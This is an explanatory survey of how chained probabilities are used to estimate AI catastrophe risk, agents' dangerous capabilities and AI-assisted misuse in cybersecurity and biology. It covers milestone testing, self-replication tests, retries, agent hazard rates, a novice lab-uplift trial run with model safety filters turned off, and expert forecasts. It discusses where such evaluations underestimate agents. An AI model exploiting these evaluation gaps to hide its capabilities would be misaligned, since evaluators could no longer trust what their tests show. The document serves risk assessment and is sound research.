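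Carlsmith points out that someone who compresses an argument into very few premises, or just forecasts the conclusion, may overlook how many things have to go wrong. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Such a prediction should be broken into parts to judge how likely it is. Fischhoff's experiments with spinners showed that people tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it at a glance. One forecaster defended breaking questions into parts by arguing that it usually corrects such overestimates in geopolitical questions.

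Jeff Kaufman gave a similar defence of his estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later), which was Yudkowsky's most extreme example of the fallacy. He said that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had looked for other routes to success and found them much less likely, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. A reader replied that conditioning is harder than it sounds. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and Kaufman would then need to change nearly all his estimates for the later steps.

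The same bias can also make a risk look too large. Someone who lists many ways for a disaster to happen, and gives each a modest probability, will arrive at a high total. In an online dialogue about AI risk, one character argues that two dozen things will change once AI systems are stronger than humans, and that developers are unlikely to handle them all correctly on the first try. If developers had an independent 95% chance of handling each change correctly, their chance of handling all 24 would be only 29%. To reach 90% overall, they would need a 99.6% chance on each, which sounds absurdly confident. But the problems may not be independent, since one good method could solve most of them at once.

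### Whether survival needs the long chain

Carlsmith also stated his premises in reverse, as reasons things will go well, to try to guard against the effects of wording. In the short version, humanity avoids catastrophe if advanced agents don't arrive (35%), if they arrive but aligned ones are not much harder to build than misaligned ones (65%), or if aligned ones are much harder to build but the agents still don't take over (80%). Together, these give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

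Soares objected that the reversed version does nothing about the multiple-stage fallacy, because any one of its three claims is enough for survival. Someone who gives each claim 50% will conclude that survival is 87.5% likely, which is equivalent to the 12.5% chance of catastrophe from the original version. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the reversed version to deal with a different problem, which is that people feel it is more responsible to give any claim a low probability.

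Soares thinks a fair test would treat survival as the outcome that requires several things to happen. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take that problem seriously and handle it competently. If these conditions are assigned probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares used these numbers to illustrate the form of the argument and did not endorse them. Both his chain and Carlsmith's look cautious, but his puts the chance of catastrophe at 77.5% and Carlsmith's puts it at 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups similarly disagreed about which outcome requires many things to happen.

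Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that all three requirements were necessary. For instance, humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a research community that wasn't very competent might solve the problem if it were easy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three are necessary, and that survival is otherwise 90% likely. The chance of survival then rises from 22.5% to 56%. Yudkowsky criticizes others for treating optional steps as required, and Soares's chain is therefore open to the same criticism. Carlsmith, by contrast, had asked which of his own premises a catastrophe could happen without.

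### A ten-step forecast of transformative AI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used a longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They were forecasting a technology, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and not a catastrophe. Their ten steps, with each probability conditional on the earlier ones, fall into three groups:

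| Group | Steps | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Inventing the algorithms (60%); making AI learn faster than humans (40%) | 24% |
| Hardware | Running costs below $25 an hour (16%); cheap, capable robots (60%); a huge increase in chips and power (46%) | 4.4% |
| Avoiding disruption | Regulation (70%); caution or delay caused by AI itself (90%); war (70%); pandemics (90%); depressions (95%) | 38% |

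The product of all ten is 0.4%. Ten coin flips would have given 0.1%.

The five steps about disruption are the easiest to challenge as unnecessary, because a war or a depression might delay the technology without pushing it past 2043. But removing all five only raises the total to 1.1%. The robots are required because the definition covers physical work. The hardware steps affect the total most, and their conditional probabilities are the hardest to estimate. If the first two steps have succeeded, AI systems that learn faster than people could help design chips and robots, so an assessor has to imagine how quickly that work would go with their help. The total would be 2% if each hardware step had a 60% chance, and 4.6% if each had an 80% chance.

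Superforecasters who were asked about AGI by 2043 without a list of steps gave it a 12% chance, 30 times the 0.4% estimate. They may have had a less demanding definition in mind, so we can't attribute the whole gap to multiplying the steps' probabilities. The definition behind the 0.4% also limits what that figure implies about risk. Carlsmith's first premise requires AI that beats the best humans at some powerful tasks, and a system could do that even if it cost far more than $25 an hour and no robots existed.

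## Testing agents milestone by milestone

People who fill in a chain like Carlsmith's must guess the probability of every step. When the outcome is a task that an AI agent can attempt, evaluators can measure these probabilities instead. They can also compare the product of the probabilities with the result of an end-to-end test, in which the agent attempts the whole task from the start. Agent testing is therefore one of the few areas where researchers can check directly whether multiplying gives a figure that is too low or too high.

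### How the milestone method works

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024 for dangerous tasks at which agents rarely succeed. As Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues explain in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), evaluators divide the task into ordered subtasks, or milestones. For each milestone, they start the agent from a state in which the earlier ones are complete and record how often it succeeds. That state can come from a solution written by a person or from an earlier run in which the agent got that far. Evaluators then apply the chain rule of probability, multiplying these success rates to estimate how often the agent would complete the whole task.

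When success is rare, the method needs far fewer runs than end-to-end testing. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each with a probability of 10%, so it completes the whole task one time in 10,000. If evaluators run the whole task 400 times, there is a 96% chance that they see no successes. About 90% of those runs fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the other three. If evaluators instead run the agent 100 times at each milestone, they can expect about ten successes at each. The product of the four measured success rates will typically be off by about 64% of the true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100.

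Engineers use the same idea to estimate rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds on a version that scores how close an outcome is to the rare event and uses higher and higher scores as the stages. Reaching the top score requires passing the lower ones, so every stage is necessary by definition. This isn't guaranteed for an agent's milestones, because the agent might reach the final outcome without passing all of them.

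### A test on ten tasks

Højmark's team tested the method on ten tasks, most from a benchmark called GAIA. The agents had to use a command line, run Python code and solve logic and maths problems. They ran on GPT-4o, or on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for some easier tasks. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone.

The researchers first counted an end-to-end run as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. Under this rule, the true success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the right final answer as a success, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten, and the milestone estimates were too low.

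In most cases the gap was a factor of about 2 or less. On a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, for example, the milestone estimate was 39%, while the agent gave the right final answer in 79% of runs. The exception was the task with the lowest success rate, where the estimate was 0.1% and the agent succeeded in 3 runs out of 100. Three successes are too few to measure a 30-fold gap precisely, but the method is meant to help with tasks where success is rare.

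The estimates were too low because milestones describe only one path to the answer, and agents found others. In one problem, the researchers expected the agent to calculate a speed in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. Agents could also sometimes guess an intermediate result or do the steps in a different order. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which suits the method, so they expect larger errors on open-ended work such as debugging a big program. The models tested are now old, but newer agents are unlikely to find fewer alternative paths.

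Phuong's team used a second method to estimate the agent's chance of passing milestones it never passed. At each step, the agent produces several suggestions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and a human expert picks the first one likely to make progress. Picking suggestion number i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i × (i + 1)), so picking the third divides it by 12.

Picking the first suggestion halves the estimate even at an easy step, where almost any suggestion would work and the estimate should barely change. Ten such steps give an estimate of 1 in 1,024 for a task that the agent might nearly always complete. In the tests, this method's estimates were too low on every task and only weakly related to the true rates.

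### Retries and retained progress

Multiplying the probabilities of passing each milestone gives the probability that an agent completes one run without a failure. A deployed agent may try many times, and its chances then depend on how much progress it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compares two extremes. With full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start, as might happen if each failure set off an alarm and the agent lost its access. With full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, much as a hacker keeps a stolen password after a failed break-in.

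Take the four milestones at 10% again and allow 50 attempts, where one attempt is one try at one milestone. With full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a streak could end at any attempt from the 4th to the 50th, which gives 47 possibilities, each with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The agent's chance of finishing is therefore at most 47 × 0.1^4, or 0.47%. For B attempts at k milestones, each with probability p, the general limit is:

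(B − k + 1) × p^k

With full retention, the agent needs any four successes in 50 attempts and has about a 75% chance of getting them. The same milestone results are therefore compatible with a risk below 0.5% and a risk of about 75%.

Models often fail every attempt in tests of dangerous abilities. Phuong's team ran two early Gemini models ten times each at every milestone of a four-milestone task, and each model failed all forty of its attempts. The team estimated that the probability of success in one complete run was below one in 2,700. Forty failures don't prove that the probability is zero, because a model with an 8.8% chance at each milestone would still fail all forty attempts in 2.5% of such tests.

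Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts a model with this record could make before its risk of completing the task might reach 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The table's middle row applies their formula to an agent whose progress is saved after the second milestone.

| What a failure erases | Chance of finishing in 50 attempts, at 10% per milestone | Attempts allowed after ten failures at each milestone |
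|---|---|---|
| Everything | At most 0.47% | 169 |
| Progress since the last save, halfway through | At most 11.3% | 20 |
| Nothing | 75% | 10 |

To keep the risk below 1% for 50 attempts, evaluators would need to see 8 failures at each milestone with full reset, but 55 with full retention. Ten runs per milestone are therefore enough with full reset but far too few with full retention. Evaluators have to know how much progress a failure would erase in the real world before they decide how many tests to run.

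These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the agent can reach the goal only by passing every milestone in order, but the ten-task experiment found that agents often have another route. They also assume that the agent's chance of success on each attempt is no higher than it was in the test, regardless of what has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures would violate this second assumption.

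Multiplying the milestones' pass rates can also give the wrong figure if they have a hidden common cause, as in the earlier example of steps that share an uncertainty. Suppose one computer network in ten is badly run, and the agent passes all four milestones on those networks and none on the others. Tests on randomly chosen networks will show a pass rate of one in ten for each milestone, which multiplies to one in 10,000, but the agent will pass all four one time in ten. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that multiplying confidence estimates for each step of an agent's work can also give a figure that is too low or too high, even if each estimate is perfectly calibrated.

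The last assumption is that the prepared states represent the states an agent would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata's team stresses that evaluators can't check this with the milestone tests alone. Evaluators have to compare those tests with end-to-end runs, which are hardest to use when success is very rare.

An average success rate can also mislead evaluators about how often an agent will succeed when it can retry. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish the chance that one attempt succeeds from the chance that at least one of several does. For a dangerous task, the second usually matters more. In their example, an agent has a 20% success rate on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% on the rest, for an average of 35%. If every task had a 35% success rate, the agent would succeed at least once in three tries 73%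 of the time. The true figure is 61%, because many of the retries are on tasks the agent usually fails. Running the same tests more often doesn't correct the estimate if the test tasks differ from those the agent will meet in use.

RepliBench, an early set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), splits self-replication into components and allows for retries. The best model had a better than 50% chance of success within ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. If the tries are independent, a 50% chance within ten tries means about a 7% chance on each try. Multiplying the ten-try figures to estimate the chance of completing every component assumes that the agent gets ten tries at each one without losing its progress.

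### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

If an agent has to pass every one of many small steps to complete a long task, its success rate should fall steadily as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) tested this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using data from METR. METR had given AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured the length of each by how long it takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

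Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is always the same if it hasn't failed yet. For a task of length t and a 50% time horizon of h, this gives:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The formula also implies that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes. The first is 25% of the second, which Ord considered close enough to 32% given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of required subtasks and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

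He changed his mind in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to describe how the hazard changes during a task:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is less than 1, and rises if k is more than 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, around 0.6 for most models, and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard, but on only 74% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 84%. If agents do become less likely to fail as a task goes on, extrapolating from their failure rate early in a task would underestimate their success on long tasks.

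But the same curve can appear when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for an agent and the other half have a half-life of 8 hours. The agent then succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, it would succeed on 34% of two-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 45%, because most of its successes come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't show whether the hazard falls within tasks, since even a hazard that rises within each task can produce a curve that seems to show a falling one.

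Running the same task more than once gives more information. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 45%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances always match if the hazard is constant within each task and long and short tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones. Two successes on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a task longer than two hours if the hazard falls, or shorter than two hours if it rises.

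Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older set, the results suggested a rising one. In the newer set, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured. Where the hazard does seem to rise, the reason may be that mistakes build up as the agent works, or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI.

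The calculation also rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, such as that separate runs of a task are independent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the horizons themselves increasingly depend on analytical choices, because METR's tasks are becoming too easy for the best models. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

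Ord's formula is still a reasonable first guess for tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but researchers have little evidence for predicting success on much shorter or longer tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, yet the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve.

### A million steps without an error

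Errors multiply only if nothing corrects them along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle takes at least 63 moves with six disks and at least 1,048,575 with 20. In earlier tests, leading models had solved it reliably only up to five or six disks.

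The researchers gave each move to several fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. The researchers also threw out answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these were more likely to be wrong.

If each answer is right with probability p, the errors are independent and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), then the chance of choosing the right move with a lead of k votes is:

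1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This table shows what the formula gives if one answer in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly the error rate they found.

| Votes ahead | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of getting every move right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote needed) | 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 10^455 |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. An assessor who had tested individual steps and multiplied the results would have called this impossible, even if each result was accurate, because they would have wrongly counted a failed answer as a failed step.

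Voting works only if the copies don't tend to make the same mistake. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting, so the errors were not completely independent.

The puzzle was also unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, and the system could easily check whether two answers matched. An agent trying to break into a company would have to work out the steps itself. Some of its actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, would take effect immediately, so it couldn't test three versions and keep the best. Voting could still help it plan or write code before it acted.

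### When the prepared states are too clean

The ten-task experiment and the million-step puzzle both show how multiplying can give too low a figure. The method can also give too high a figure if the prepared states are better than those the agent would produce. For example, on the task with the lowest success rate in the ten-task experiment, the agent passed the first of two milestones in seven of 100 runs, and its solutions were poor. The estimate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second milestone started from those solutions and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. The true rate, for runs that followed the set path, was about 1%.

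*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger sets of tests on software projects, in which agents either start each stage from correct code or have to build on their own earlier work.

- SWE-Milestone has 98 milestones in seven software projects. Agents scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from a clean copy of the code. The best score was 38% when they worked on the same code throughout. On one project, an agent's score fell from 93% to 21%.
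- ChainSWE has 100 chains of bugs, with about three bugs in each. Agents fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they had to build on their own changes. Nearly half of their failures on later bugs were on ones that the same agents could fix from correct code.

These are average scores for single stages, so they show that tests from clean states can overstate the success rates an assessor would multiply together. For a chain of three bugs, using 58.9% for each bug gives about a 20% chance of fixing all three, while using 36.5% gives about 5%. This is only a rough guide, because the averages hide differences between chains, but it suggests that testing from clean states could make an estimate four times too high even for a short chain. The error would usually grow with the number of stages.

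An agent's own earlier mistakes are one likely reason for the drop. The agent may also lose track of the goal or get distracted by the long record of its actions. A milestone test removes these problems at every stage, and it often tells the agent what to do next, which may have been the hardest thing to work out. Peng and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide in advance what the agent will see at each stage, multiply the success rates for the stages, and only then run the whole task. If an agent fixes each of four faults 80% of the time, it should fix all four 41% of the time. A result of 10% would mean that something about the longer task makes it harder, but finding out what would take further experiments.

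Full runs can also go much better than the product predicts. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models tasks that required 16 operations on tables of data. At each step, the model chose one of two actions and wrote the command for it. If the command was wrong, the system rejected it, displayed an error message and left the work so far unchanged. The model could issue up to 32 commands.

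The researchers also tested the models on steps 5 to 16, starting from correct prepared states. The table compares those results with the results of 20 full runs for each model. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the second.

| Model | Correct commands from prepared states | Chance of 12 in a row | Chance of 16 correct in 32 independent tries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
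| Larger (27 billion parameters) | 82.1% | 9% | Over 99% | 16 of 20 |
| Smaller (8 billion parameters) | 55.8% | 0.1% | About 80% | 0 of 20 |

Multiplying gives 9% for the larger model, but the model completed 80% of the tasks because it could try again after a mistake. If its retries had been independent, it would have completed nearly all of them. The smaller model had the same number of retries and completed none, although independent retries would have given it a good chance. It probably kept repeating its mistakes. Keeping progress after a failure helps an agent only if it then does something different, and a test of single steps doesn't measure whether it will. The 20 tasks are a small sample, but they are enough to show that neither calculation holds in general.

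Agents can recover even after failing every milestone that evaluators check. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a set of scientific imaging problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 5 of the 7 problems for which both its plan and its pieces of code had been correct. It also solved 3 of the 22 for which both had been wrong, by reviewing and fixing its work. A calculation that treats every milestone as required would have predicted no successes among those 22.

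End-to-end tests can also miss what an agent could do after the step where it fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), on AI agents for computer security, describes a test of whether agents could reuse something they had obtained earlier in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at this, but in most of its failed runs it had never obtained the thing it was supposed to reuse. Assessors of dangerous abilities could similarly underestimate an agent that fails at an early step but would be good at all the later ones. Its end-to-end score would be zero, but it might complete the task if a person did the early step for it.

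## Estimating misuse step by step in biology and cybersecurity

The milestone tests in the previous section measure what an agent can do alone. Other assessments estimate how much harm people could do with a model's help, which also depends on how many would try and what they could do without it. Assessors use the term "uplift" for how much more people can do with the model than without it.

An assessor first chooses a type of attacker and target, then lists the stages an attack has to pass, much like one branch of a reactor event tree. She estimates the chance of success at each stage with and without the model, multiplies along the chain, and combines the result with three other quantities:

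expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success at each of four stages | 50%, 60%, 40%, 50% | 60%, 65%, 50%, 55% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6% | 10.7% |
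| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $12 million | $36.8 million |

No estimated input rises by more than 30%, but the expected damage triples. An assessor who overestimates every input by this much could report a tripling when nothing has changed.

Counting attempts accounts for some of the retries that a single chain leaves out. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts a year have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one success. For a catastrophe, that chance matters more than the average damage.

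### From benchmark scores to stage probabilities

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, presents nine models of this kind. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, the researchers took the stages from a standard list of 14 attacker objectives and generally kept only those where failure would end the attack.

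The researchers estimated the risk without AI from incident data and threat reports, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. To estimate the risk with AI, they used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI model that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. The experts then estimated an attacker's chance of passing a given stage with that model's help.

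Linking a benchmark score to a stage takes expert judgment, because nobody has data on how benchmark scores relate to the success of real attacks. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts made this judgment for a single probability, which they put at 25% without AI and 30% to 35% with the models of the time.

A full scenario takes much more work. The one about ransomware attacks on small companies has ten inputs and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop, and then revised them.

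For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They could compare the simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts indeed expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

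### How the uncertainty carries through

Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's range for each input. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every input and multiplies the values together. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, which is like multiplying each Carlsmith reviewer's answers together before averaging across reviewers.

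For the human experts, a few very high simulated values pulled the average risk above at least three-quarters of all the simulated values. The average alone does not show this skew.

The experts judged each stage assuming that the attacker had passed the previous one. That is enough only if passing one stage requires passing all the earlier ones, and the researchers acknowledge that real attacks don't always follow the listed order. An attacker who has passed six stages is also probably more skilled than one who has passed only the sixth.

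### What drives the cyber results

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimate fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But at least part of the reduction is an artefact of the method, because the experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the skewed ones used for the risk without AI, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

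None of the four main inputs explained most of the increase across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so much of it would remain even with better tests of the stages. The human experts also disagreed far more about the quantities than about the probabilities.

The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the skill of deceiving people, so this result depends mostly on a language model's assumptions about AI and phishing.

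The models follow one main path per scenario and leave out other ways an attacker might succeed, which makes the estimates too low. They also assume that attackers can get around every safeguard on the AI model and that defenders don't adapt, which makes the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for comparing scenarios and identifying which estimates experts disagree about.

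### A laboratory trial with novices

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes a similar approach in biology, using capability test results to estimate annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. It stresses the need for better evidence. Researchers now have a randomised trial for one part of the chain, how much a model helps an untrained person in the laboratory.

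*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

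The participants worked alone on five general laboratory tasks, without instructions. Three of these were core tasks that together model the process of producing a virus, and the main measure was the share of participants who completed all three. The trial used a virus that can't replicate by itself.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
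| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture (80% against 63%).

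The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 19% and 40% on the core tasks. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The pooled results suggest that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people took part in every step and a lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones.

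### Multiplying the trial's results

Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group. The actual rates of completing all three were 5.5 and 2.7 times higher.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances of completing each one. But the published rates cover everyone in the group, not only those who had completed the earlier tasks.

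The difference is large here. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who produced the virus had completed two of the three core tasks. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced it also completed the cloning task (56%), compared with 18% of the whole group. In the AI group, four of the 14 who produced it did (29%), compared with 16% of that whole group. People who were good at one task were probably better at the others too, and the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions had less chance of completing any of them.

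Multiplying the three ratios in the table suggests that AI raised the success rate on the whole sequence by 62%, but the observed rate was 21% lower with AI. The interval for the whole sequence includes both figures, so we can't tell from the trial which is closer to the truth.

Even the measure for the whole sequence is not a true end-to-end test. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. A novice attempting the whole process would face more stages, which would lower the chance of success. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or help from others.

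### Written tests and laboratory work

AI models did far better on written tests than these results suggest. A METR post (2026) by one of the trial's co-authors notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Models also helped novices much more on written and computer-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' average score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5% with the internet alone to 28% with AI. Across all the tests, their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is about 3.4 times 5%, so the figure appears to be an odds ratio.

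An assessor who assumed a fivefold gain at each of three difficult stages would expect a 125-fold increase overall. According to the pooled analysis of the laboratory trial, the models of that time were unlikely to provide even a threefold gain on a typical task.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Novices may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next. In the cloning task, the models often gave incorrect answers. Watching someone do a procedure may also teach more than reading about it, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some people may have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check this.

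The gap may be smaller in cybersecurity, where both the benchmark and the attack take place on a computer. SaferAI's models still depend on experts' guesses about how large the gap is.

### What the trial can't say about newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The trial's upper limit of 2.62 therefore doesn't apply to the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Newer models may also give better help with images, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI models.

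The internet group's result remains useful because it doesn't depend on any model. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how often novices would succeed without AI, and later trials can use the 6.6% as a baseline.

METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster written tests. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, while companies typically have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. The post also notes that the trial covers only novices. Measuring how much AI helps teams of experts would require a different and harder experiment.

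### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute) reports what 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists had predicted for the trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the closest, at 8% and 16%.

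The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

Forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeed, compared with 5% without it. Given this fivefold gain, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, or about 2.3 times. If an outbreak could happen only through novices, and nothing else changed, the risk should also rise fivefold. One simple interpretation is that the forecasters attributed about a third of the original risk to people who would benefit this much, since 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 is about 2.3. The rest would come from routes such as laboratory accidents and trained scientists.

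The institute had asked broader questions in an earlier study. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. These are the median expert's answers:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
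| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA and RNA orders | 0.4% |

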